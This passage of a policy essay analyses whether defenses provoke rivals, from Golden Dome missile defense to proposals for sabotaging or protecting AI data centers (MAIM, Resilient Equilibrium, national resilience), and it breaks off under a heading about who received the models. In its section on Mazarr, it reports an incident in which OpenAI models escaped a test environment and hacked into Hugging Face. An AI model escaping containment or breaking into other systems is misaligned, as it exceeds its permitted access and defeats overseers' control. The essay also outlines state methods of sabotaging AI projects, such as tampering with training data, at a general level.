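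A more worrying Russian project also predates Trump's order. In November 2026 German newspapers reported a risk that Russia would put a nuclear weapon in orbit by the end of the year, according to Adevărul's *Bomba de pe orbită* (2026), a Romanian newspaper article. The Kremlin dismissed the reports. Washington has warned publicly about the project since 2024, and Russia launched a satellite apparently connected with it in February 2022, nearly three years before the order. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once. A defense with thousands of satellites in low orbits would be an obvious target, but Russia already had reason enough to want such a weapon because American forces depended on satellites for communications and reconnaissance.

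### Can an ineffective defense provoke?

Lamb and Grego argue that Russia and China have reason to respond even if Golden Dome cannot stop a major attack, because a rival reacts both to what a defense can do now and to what it may be able to do later. A program with an enormous budget and an order to stop attacks by major powers gives the rival reason to prepare for it to work, even if that is unlikely. The United States could then face more nuclear weapons without a working defense against them.

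In a hypothetical example, a rival can count on 100 of its warheads surviving a first strike and wants at least 50 to get through. The American defense can stop 10 warheads, but the rival thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the defense will be able to stop 150 in ten years. Building new missiles also takes ten years, so waiting may leave the rival too little time to respond. It therefore starts building enough missiles now for 200 warheads to survive. If the defense never improves, 190 warheads would get through, compared with 100 if the United States had built no defense.

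The reasoning depends on how long each side needs. In the 1980s Soviet planners mostly studied cheap countermeasures and waited. Russia could do something similar today, because many of its missiles can carry more warheads than they now do, and with New START gone it can add them fairly quickly. Lamb and Grego write that Russia may do this, not that it has. China has less in reserve and would need to start earlier. Waiting is also riskier than in the 1980s, because companies now launch thousands of satellites within a few years and no treaty prohibits missile interceptors in orbit.

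The program's prospects are less impressive than the order. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported on November 19 that a Republican-led Senate committee had cut the administration's request for the coming year. The committee objected to the program's dependence on special budget bills that one party passes alone. The White House then asked for $5 billion in a temporary spending bill and warned that the program could not otherwise continue production already under way, according to UA.News' *White House seeks additional agency funding from Congress*. Flight tests of space interceptors are not due to begin until 2027. A cautious Chinese planner might still prepare for the full system, but has more reason to doubt it than in January 2025.

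Lamb and Grego also object that interceptors in space would make crises more dangerous. A commander with 30 seconds to decide would have to leave most of the decision to software, and the system might fire at a harmless space launch by mistake. This danger would arise only after deployment, but it would arise even if the shield could not stop a large attack.

### The case for building it

Representative Joe Wilson, who cosponsored a bill to establish Golden Dome, says in *Debatable* (Chalfant 2026) that the system would make attacking the United States "unfeasible". CBO's analysis contradicts him about attacks by Russia and China, though other supporters have better arguments.

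CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity with China* points out that Russia and China had been expanding their nuclear and missile forces for years before Golden Dome. For most of that time, the United States limited its homeland defense to threats from rogue states and kept 44 interceptors. If that restraint did not persuade China to keep a small arsenal, continuing it might not either. This is a good reason to doubt that Golden Dome is causing the present buildup, but it could still lead Russia and China to expand further. The earlier restraint also lacked the promise they valued most, a treaty limit on how many interceptors the United States could add.

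Supporters also want to stop small attacks. In a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states, an enemy might fire a few missiles at the United States to frighten it into giving up. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that such a strike by Russia or China could involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. A president without a defense would have to choose between giving way and retaliating. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that defenses give leaders time and options. CBO's analysts agreed that their system might deter or defeat small raids, but warned that it "could also prompt a peer adversary to increase the size of such raids" (quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*). Supporters could reasonably welcome this, because a raid large enough to get through would look much more like all-out war and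 an enemy would be less likely to try it, though the result would be much worse if it did.

A defense of selected sites would keep some of these benefits with less risk. The "Golden Zones" proposal would replace the national shield with defenses around military bases, command centers and some critical infrastructure. Guetlein's first stage is closer to this proposal than to Trump's order. But the ABM Treaty's ban on laying the groundwork for a national defense is gone, so Russia and China have no assurance that the first stage will not lead to a national shield.

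## Threats to sabotage AI projects and the case against protecting data centers

Missile defenses alarmed rivals because they might one day stop a retaliatory strike. Protecting AI data centers raises the same worry. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares training data, when the paper came out in March 2025.

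*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed attacking data centers. He called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development and wanted the countries that joined to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Those airstrikes would have enforced an existing agreement, whereas under MAIM the threats come first and may lead to agreements later.

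### Why a state might sabotage a rival's project

The argument starts from what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. A country that achieved this first might gain a decisive strategic advantage. A rival could not rely on the leader's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and would also have to fear the leader losing control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, conclude that powerful states would see such a project as an imminent threat to their existence.

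Those states would also have the means to act. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to begin with espionage, to learn what to attack, and then move to covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. Only then would its leaders consider physical strikes on data centers, followed by wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds assassinations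 of leading researchers and, at the top of its list, high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the continental United States.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to keep this balance from turning into a war. States should tell each other which activities would trigger sabotage and how they would escalate. They should develop cyberattacks that can disable a project, so they don't have to use missiles, and build data centers far from cities. Inspections could help them distinguish a bid for dominance from a data center that only serves customers. States should also agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses.

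### The argument against missile defense, applied to computers

Under MAIM, each superpower would leave its AI projects exposed and protect its means of sabotage, just as each left its cities exposed and protected its missiles under mutual assured destruction. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's April 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM wrote that states should "work to preserve the mutual vulnerability of AI projects" and that a country could threaten to attack a rival's large underground data center while the rival was still building it.

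The case against defense has fewer exceptions for AI projects than it had for missiles. Critics of missile defenses for cities accepted stronger silos, but under MAIM no protection for an AI project is similarly harmless, since anything that keeps saboteurs out also helps the project continue. A well-protected project also wouldn't need a separate first-strike weapon, because if it succeeded it could produce the weapons itself.

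The best reason to leave AI projects exposed to sabotage is that a nervous rival can then afford to wait. Suppose a government thinks that another country's project has a 50 percent chance of producing a decisive advantage if nobody interferes. Sabotage today would stop the project nine times out of ten, reducing that chance to 5 percent. But the other country is moving its computers into tunnels, and once they are there, sabotage would work only three times out of ten, leaving a 35 percent chance. The government then has a strong reason to attack before the tunnels are finished, even if it is unsure what the project is for. If the computers stay where they are, sabotage will work just as well next year, so the government can use the time to learn the project's purpose.

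MAIM is also less grim than mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine it is modeled on, because it threatens machines rather than people. However, data centers can be rebuilt, so the threat of losing them deters less than the threat of losing a city.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War but recommend nearly the reverse. They want the United States to deter conflict partly by making its AI industry more resilient, arguing that an attack is less tempting if it would achieve little. The comparison with silos fits a data center that supports an economy and armed forces roughly level with the rival's, but not one that is close to giving its owner dominance. The same building could serve either purpose, and the difference might lie only in the software.

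How well protection would work is also uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers might spread training over many sites or move it underground, and that they could rebuild what they lost. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fortifying a project against all these threats would take a lot of time and money, slowing the project down. They are probably right for the next few years. But a rival has the most reason to act quickly while the defenses are unfinished.

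### Delaney's advice and his estimates

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers what would follow if the United States accepted or rejected MAIM, but does not say which it should do.

He suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centers in remote places, away from important military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. They should also forgo "level 5" cybersecurity, the highest level on a RAND scale, which is meant to keep out even the most capable states. Rivals could then see more of what a project was doing and stop it by hacking, which would make missile strikes less likely.

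Those who would rather the United States race should favor hardening data centers in advance and investing in training spread over many sites. They should also want Washington to threaten severe retaliation for sabotage while convincing China that the United States does not plan to use a decisive advantage to crush it. This would be hard to do, because a country that hardens its data centers and threatens saboteurs looks much like one preparing to seek dominance.

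Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one would mind sharing the future with China. In either case, he recommends research on verifying agreements and on AI safety.

He also estimates how likely the MAIM argument is to come true, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

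| Step | Estimate | A reason to expect it | A reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could widen quickly once AI does the research | Nuclear deterrence might survive even superintelligence |
| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China could not trust American promises | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
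| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Work might continue in hardened or scattered sites |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by at least six months. It is better read as the chance of the whole sequence, because his second step already includes a six-month delay and the first two steps alone give 42 percent. The 25 percent figure leaves out the 17 percentage points in which Chinese attacks do serious damage and the United States does not back down, which are the cases most likely to end in a major war.

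The estimates are one researcher's judgments. If each were ten points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent. The estimates also affect each other, as Delaney says, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

### Red lines and credibility

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could advance by steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM has a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that governments could clarify it or add earlier ones through discussions.

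Defining a recursion as fully autonomous research, and excluding research that AI merely assists, helps less than it seems to in detecting when one has begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. If the role of human researchers shrinks gradually, a foreign spy will have trouble telling when research became fully autonomous.

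Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point against MAIM, citing the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which said that the United States might respond to a damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They ask whether China would then dare to sabotage an American AI project. Both points seem sound, but together they weaken the case for MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat keeps China from attacking the power grid, it may also keep China from attacking the power plant next to a data center.

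Physical strikes are even harder to threaten credibly. Delaney notes that if China launched a long-range missile at the United States, it apparently could not show the Americans that the missile was not nuclear. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts the threat because an attacker might have to hit hundreds of targets using unreliable intelligence. He would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories.

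Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a country from pursuing its AI program. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND pointed out that the country loses the program whether it halts the work or a rival sabotages it. A determined government might therefore prefer to keep racing and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even then, because the threat could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. Their reply is reasonable, but these effects would slow a race that deterrence had failed to prevent.

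### Poor visibility and the pressure to act early

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to expect mistakes. Counting chips and data centers can miss better algorithms, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost comparatively little. Progress may come in sudden jumps. The work is divided among many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. And a spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress has probably learned enough to copy it, so each side has reason to hide its work.

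A country that buys many chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service might therefore be attacked needlessly. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack it once it seems close to success, and so decides to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), since they think the risk of escalation rises both under a deterrence regime and in an open race.

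Arnold's spiral may be weaker than its nuclear counterpart for another reason. The commenter who defended MAIM pointed out that sabotaging a country's AI project would not generally stop that country from sabotaging yours, since its hackers and missiles would remain. Striking first would therefore gain little if the victim could promptly do the same. The pressure to strike early would return if either side thought the other was only weeks from success or about to finish fortifying its data centers.

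The vulnerability to sabotage that MAIM depends on may not last. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any such regime will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep reducing the resources a project needs. A project that fits in an ordinary warehouse is hard to find, and its owner could hide it there without breaking any promise about tunnels. Inspections might make the regime last longer, but the rivals would have to agree to them while projects still needed large data centers.

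So far, states have done almost nothing that would test these arguments. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that states did not yet operate by clear MAIM principles. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Delaney reports that many influential people in China doubt that current methods could produce it. A Chinese break-in at an American AI company would not settle the matter, because governments spy on foreign industries for many reasons. An attack on data centers during a war over Taiwan would not settle it either, since the data centers might be targets simply because the American armed forces used them.

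### What weak security costs

A company that leaves itself vulnerable to Chinese intelligence may also be vulnerable to criminals. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns that AI systems skilled at hacking or virology could help small groups cause catastrophes. A thief who copies such a model can run it anywhere, and nobody can take it back. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker had acted alone, with no connection to a foreign government. That may have been a fair reason not to treat the breach as a national security matter, but a policy of tolerating foreign spies should still keep lone attackers out.

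Hendrycks and his co-authors propose making AI projects secure against terrorists and other rogue actors but not against superpowers. This is easier with physical attacks than with hacking, because guards and fences can stop a few armed men but not a missile. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centers are becoming more valuable targets for physical attack and recommends that Congress update their security. Much of that could probably be done without undermining MAIM. The gap between what criminals and states can do may be narrower in hacking, and AI that is good at hacking would narrow it further. A foreign government that steals a model might also fail to keep it safe.

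A project could instead secure its model files and leave its power lines exposed. Stealing a model requires copying those files, but stopping a training run may only require cutting the power or cooling. Rivals would see less of the project, which Delaney gives as one reason to forgo level 5, so inspections would have to provide the information they lost.

Theft by a rival state has a more ambiguous effect. The same commenter suggested that theft counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft gives a second country the same dangerous system rather than slowing AI down as sabotage does.

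All this weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that if a rival hardens its project despite demands for transparency and intermediate escalations, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. A peaceful company also has good reasons to harden its data centers, and a foreign threat to sabotage them gives it another. IAPS, for instance, recommends replacing Chinese components in American data centers because attackers could exploit them. Beijing could see this as the removal of a useful way in. A rival would learn much more from a refusal of inspections than from the hardening itself.

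### Defending society under a threat of sabotage

Under MAIM, a rival has no direct reason to object to most defenses of society. Disease surveillance and offline hospital records do not make a training run harder to sabotage. If Jervis was right about states that are hard to destroy, a country that expects to withstand hostile uses of AI may be slower to sabotage a rival's AI project.

Some measures, such as a sturdier power grid or better cyber defenses, also protect AI projects. Societal resilience could make threats later in an escalation less effective as well. If sabotage of a project failed, the rival might threaten the country's other infrastructure, and a country that could recover quickly from an attack would have less reason to give in. A working Golden Dome would do the same against threats of missile strikes, on a much larger scale.

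Delaney recommends building data centers in remote places, mainly to save lives if a rival attacks them. This could also reduce the overlap between defending society and defending AI projects. If a remote data center had its own power plant, the government could strengthen the grid that serves cities and hospitals without protecting the AI project, and a rival could tell from satellite photographs which one the government was protecting. The separation would be expensive, and it would not help a rival identify the purpose of cyber defenses, which look the same from outside whether they guard a hospital or a training run.

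## The proposal to stabilize AI rivalry through national resilience

Mazarr would make each country hard to hurt, an approach he calls "Resilient Equilibrium" in a 2026 essay for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most mental tasks). The United States would promise not to attack China's AI projects, protect its own projects, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this more feasible and "less provocative" than MAIM, which would keep AI projects open to sabotage.

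| Part of the proposal | What the United States would do | What a rival might worry about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint and reassurance | Formally promise not to attack the other side's AI projects, cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-designed pathogens, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others | A later president could break the promise |
| Intelligence | Learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, detect accidents and misuse, and trace attacks to their source | The same knowledge would help in planning sabotage |
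| Continued investment | Keep American AI from falling far behind | An effort to stay level could put the United States far ahead |
| Resilience | Hide, disperse and defend AI projects, and prepare infrastructure and the public for disruption | A safer United States could take more risks |

Mazarr calls resilience the centerpiece. He is confident in it because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to help some fields much sooner than others. He thinks biology and strategic decisions are too complicated for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly, and discoveries take years to test and turn into products. Further progress will probably also require several new ways of building AI, which would make progress more uneven. If he is right, no country would reach a point where it could suddenly dominate the rest.

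Mazarr instead expects a growing series of smaller disasters. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, criminals might attack a power grid, or an AI system might cause harm that nobody intended. He thought the first such disaster might come within months. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, as retired Army officer George Franco recounts in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The incident supports Mazarr's warning about accidents, but it is poor evidence about how quickly AI will change the balance of power.

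### Is it less provocative than MAIM?

Mazarr's proposal would replace MAIM's threat to attack rivals' AI projects with a promise not to attack them, which is less provocative. But MAIM also gives rivals some reassurance by having each country leave its AI projects exposed, and Mazarr's proposal would remove that reassurance. China would have less reason to fear for its data centers, but it would also be less able to stop American AI projects. Whether it felt safer overall would depend on what it thought those projects could achieve.

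The proposal combines three kinds of protection, and a rival has different reasons to care about each.

Protecting society is a form of city defense, the kind of defense Cold War stability theorists distrusted most. According to War on the Rocks, the United States regards Chinese preparations for cyberattacks on American networks as a form of coercion, intended to slow mobilization in a crisis or put pressure on the public. A power grid that recovered within hours would make such attacks less useful, weakening a source of leverage China may want to keep. But spare transformers and offline records do not stop nuclear warheads, and Americans remain vulnerable as long as China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Resilience therefore threatens China's deterrent far less than a working missile shield would.

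Protecting AI projects is harder to classify, because a guarded data center resembles a hardened silo only if the project inside won't soon give its owner dominance. Frelinger and Mueller, who also favor protection, say their strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the path to AGI rather than win the race.

Mazarr also advises concealing parts of the AI industry, yet he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, because a government that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to panic. If both countries followed this advice, each would be trying to see the other's projects while hiding its own. Hardening and dispersal don't have this drawback, because a rival can still count data centers that it cannot easily destroy. The Soviet Union could not find American missile submarines at sea, but it knew how many there were. The proposal would be more reassuring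 without the concealment. Mazarr does recommend transparency about the American posture, but he does not explain how to reconcile it with concealment.

The third kind of protection, preserving the ability to retaliate, is force defense, and it is the least troubling part of the proposal. Mazarr wants the United States to keep a wide range of ways to respond, so that no attacker could expect to get away with an AI-enabled attack. He argues that MAIM, which would make the threat of striking first permanent, is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first.

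Mazarr is right about the weapons, but the theory of mutual vulnerability also required cities to stay exposed, because retaliation deters through the harm it does. If China and the United States both became very resilient, retaliating in kind for a cyberattack would do less damage and deter less. The two countries would then have to rely more on nuclear weapons or on resilience itself, which deters by denying an attacker any benefit. Neither is necessarily worse than the present situation. However, his comparison with guaranteed retaliation fits only the part of his proposal that protects the means of retaliation, and it doesn't show that protecting society is stabilizing.

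### If AI power arrives suddenly

How much pressure a hardening program puts on a rival depends on what the rival expects the protected project to achieve. In the earlier example of computers moving into tunnels, a government saw a 50 percent chance that the project would produce a decisive advantage, and waiting to sabotage it added 30 percentage points to the remaining risk. If the government instead shared Mazarr's forecast and put that chance at 1 percent, and sabotage worked as often as before, the remaining risk would be 0.1 percent if it acted now and 0.7 percent if it acted later. Waiting would then add only 0.6 percentage points, which is a weak reason to start a war.

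So the proposal is much safer if Chinese leaders share Mazarr's forecast, and he thinks they do. He writes that most reports on official Chinese views describe a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model, and in which freely available models can win lasting influence abroad. He adds that American leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. He accepts that this could change if a single, obvious threshold appeared.

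In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered how the United States should respond if China reached AGI before any American company. How much they thought the first country would gain affected how seriously they considered responses that could help American AI but undermine stability in a crisis. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored action against China's AI progress. The participants were discussing an imaginary event from the American side, but there is no obvious reason why Chinese officials would be calmer about an American breakthrough.

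Gradual progress could also lead to dominance. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones, because AGI might let a leader turn an early advantage into a lasting one. If two equal economies grew at 10 percent and 4 percent a year, the first would be about three times as large after 20 years, although its growth in any single year would not look like a bid for power. Mazarr's argument that slow change is safe therefore also depends on the country behind being able to keep catching up. His call for continued investment is meant to ensure this for the United States. China would need the same assurance, and the two countries' efforts together could look much like the race he hopes to calm.

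A government can harden its data centers with less risk while its rival thinks a decisive advantage is remote, because the rival then has little reason to attack before the work is done. This favors starting early, since if the United States waited until superintelligence seemed close, the work would begin when it was most alarming. But early hardening would also mean that if AI power did arrive suddenly, China could no longer stop American projects by modest means and would have to rely on its nuclear weapons or on American promises.

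Mazarr says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for such a moment, since neither country would feel exposed to a sudden attempt to impose hegemony. To feel that secure, China would need a resilient society and a secure retaliatory force of its own, and American resilience provides neither. If the proposal is to work as he describes, the United States has an interest in China also becoming harder to hurt.

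### Resilience as a national advantage

A second RAND author, Jackson (2026), bases the case for resilience more on competition between countries. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are inevitable in complicated systems that leave little time to correct a mistake. AI agents acting at high speed inside banks and power companies fit this description. Jackson therefore expects many AI accidents that are each too small to threaten humanity but together large enough to cancel out much of what a country gains from AI.

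Jackson divides the AI race into a sprint to develop the technology and a marathon to profit from it, and argues that resilience could decide the marathon. Suppose AI brings a country benefits worth 100 a year and causes damage worth 90. The country that develops it first gains 10 a year. A second country starts five years later but keeps the damage 5 percent lower, so it gains 14.5 a year, and its total gains overtake the first country's about 11 years after it starts. If the damage were 102, the first country would lose 2 a year and the second would still gain 3.1. These numbers are invented, but Jackson's own illustration also gives the runner-up a 5 percent cost advantage.

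The argument is sensible, and it could persuade governments that would ignore an appeal to safety. Jackson writes that "real advantage might be gained" from efforts that "armor countries against AI mishaps that occur in competing nations". These efforts include insurance, public education and better emergency planning, and they are meant for accidents rather than attacks. Even so, Chinese officials would find the argument less reassuring, because they could conclude that a well-protected United States would have less interest in preventing accidents that hurt China more than America.

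Jackson's conclusions would give such an official more to worry about. He expects resilience to help a country race toward more advanced AI by hedging against the risks, and to serve as a backstop for some of the more worrying military uses. Like Kahn on fallout shelters, Jackson advocates protection while saying it would let the country run greater risks. He also mentions in a note that rivals might refuse to tolerate one country's monopoly of AI and try to deny it the benefits, which is the possibility MAIM rests on, but he sets this aside for simplicity.

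Mazarr argues that resilience stabilizes the rivalry best if both countries have it, while Jackson sees the advantage in having more of it than a competitor. The two aims often require the same measures, such as hospital backups, but they lead to different answers on whether the United States should share its methods with China and whether Chinese resilience is desirable.

Competition in resilience would still be much less dangerous than competition in warheads. Jackson notes that a company that keeps its own AI agents under control also protects everyone connected to it, and the same applies to countries with linked networks and supply chains. China could copy most of the measures without threatening anyone, and it already plans some of them. Jackson reports that its five-year plan includes a system for managing AI risks, and that a separate policy calls for risk monitoring, early warning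 and emergency response. Neither document presents these measures as a source of national advantage, and the American AI Action Plan relies mostly on speed for advantage. Jackson is proposing a change in how governments think about resilience, so his wording should not count as evidence of American intentions.

Other supporters avoid the language of rivalry. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares AI resilience to seatbelts, airbags and drink-driving laws, which helped reduce road deaths after about 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. An American government that wanted to reassure China would do better to use this description, which is accurate for most of the measures, and would lose nothing by it. The description would not settle the matter, just as Kennedy's talk of insurance did not, because a rival would also look at budgets and at whether the same agencies were fortifying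 data centers.

### How much protection there is in 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, the order created a voluntary 30-day government review before companies release their most advanced models. It also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and decides which to fix first. A related idea is to give defenders early access to powerful hacking models.

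Most of the more ambitious measures are still proposals. Franco wants civil defense to prepare for AI-enabled attacks that might strike many regions at once, leaving none able to count on help from the others. Communities would train volunteers and store food, fuel and medicine. Hospitals would prepare to treat mass casualties with damaged computer systems, and households would get help buying generators and batteries. Essential industries would follow the example of the armed forces, which plan three backups for a communications system, and would keep some procedures that work without the internet. Franco suggests that the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies to the East Coast, was worse because nobody had planned properly for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand.

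Jackson also proposes measures for accidents. Companies could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, and data center operators could learn to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without shutting off everyone's. He would set up a channel for the public to report AI misbehavior, modeled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism.

Nearly all of these measures are passive city defense. They could reduce the harm from many attacks and accidents, but the United States is still far from resilient. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Jackson cites estimates that the outage cost American companies more than $5 billion. A deliberate attack could presumably do more damage. RAND found in exercises that responders might be unable to identify in time which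 AI system to shut down, and that infrastructure might lack a way to operate without AI. Companies may also spend too little on protection because another company's carelessness could still disable their systems.

A Chinese planner would have little reason to fear American resilience at this level. As in the nuclear case, he might worry more that the defenses could stop a weakened Chinese attack than a full one. If the United States first used AI to disable most of China's hacking forces, modest defenses might cope with the rest. But China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a planner who feared losing those would have much more reason to study American missile defenses and submarine hunting than hospital backups.

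### What China has said

Neither Mazarr nor Jackson cites a Chinese official or analyst on how China would see an American program of AI resilience, so readers have to infer the reaction. Beijing has accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", but CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* connects that charge with possible American investigations into whether Chinese companies trained their models on the output of American ones, a matter unrelated to protecting society.

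The nearest recent evidence comes from Taiwan, which Franco recommends to Americans as a model of civil defense. President Lai Ching-te's office set up a Whole-of-Society Defense Resilience Committee on June 19, 2024, according to TVBS News. A handbook published in September 2025 tells citizens how to prepare for a crisis and warns them not to believe false announcements that the government has surrendered. That year's exercises simulated a sudden air raid. According to the Ministry of National Defense's *Key Points of National Defense Policy* (2025), 18 local governments each chose three districts where residents practiced entering shelters, and the drills included public transport and shops for the first time.

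Taiwan's case differs from American AI resilience in important ways. China claims Taiwan and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Taiwan's program prepares for an invasion or bombardment, mostly with conventional weapons. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and could not dominate China however safe its people became. Its shelters therefore cannot support a disarming first strike and can only make Taiwan harder to coerce or conquer.

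Taiwanese officials nevertheless keep denying that the island's defense preparations are provocative. In June 2026, Lai said that Taiwan's efforts to defend itself were "absolutely not acts of provocation" (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *President Lai presides over eighth meeting of Whole-of-Society Defense Resilience Committee*, 2026). Two weeks later, Lin Fei-fan, who oversees the resilience program, complained that people often portray the preparations as a provocation. Reuters' *Taiwan's preparations to face a Chinese attack are not a provocation* reports that Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond.

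Chinese spokesmen have mostly expressed contempt. On July 30, 2026, a defense ministry spokesman said that the more Lai's party called for "all-out defense", the fewer people would fight for it. China Daily's *Mainland criticizes DPP 'all-out defense' campaign in Taiwan* (2026) reports that he cited more than 4,000 Taiwanese volunteers who had paid penalties to leave the armed forces early. Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP authorities spread panic via war drills* (2026) reports that in August another spokesman called Taiwan's annual Han Kuang military exercise a bluff and a waste of money, and accused the authorities of spreading panic about war. Soviet spokesmen made the same two charges in 1961, calling American shelters both useless and a way of preparing the public for war.

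Beijing has used harsher language about military measures. In April 2026 the Taiwan Affairs Office said that combat-readiness drills exposed an attempt to "seek independence through military buildup", and blamed Lai's party for causing confrontation, as quoted in Global Times' *Ongoing so-called drills expose DPP authorities’ sinister attempt to seek independence* (2026). In October 2025 the defense ministry answered Lai's plans for a missile shield, called T-Dome, and a larger defense budget by accusing him of promoting independence and deceiving the public, according to Connell's *Weekly PRC Media Review* (2025). These few statements fit the theory that active defense alarms a rival more than passive defense does. But in each one Beijing complains mainly about independence and does not claim that shelters would help Taiwan attack.

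China's actions are also hard to connect with Taiwan's civil defense. Chinese forces held large exercises around Taiwan in December 2025, which the Taiwan Affairs Office justified as a warning against separatism and outside interference. The statement in Xinhua's *PLA drills a stern warning to "Taiwan independence" separatist forces, external interference* (2025) does not mention Taiwan's resilience program. China had held similar exercises in August 2022 and May 2024, before the resilience committee existed. China would probably apply most of this pressure over the sovereignty dispute even if Taiwan had no civil defense.

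## Giving defenders the strongest AI hacking tools first

American AI companies have already put one form of societal resilience into practice. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI later did something similar. China was left out, and its response within months provides some direct evidence of how a rival reacts.

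### Who received the models

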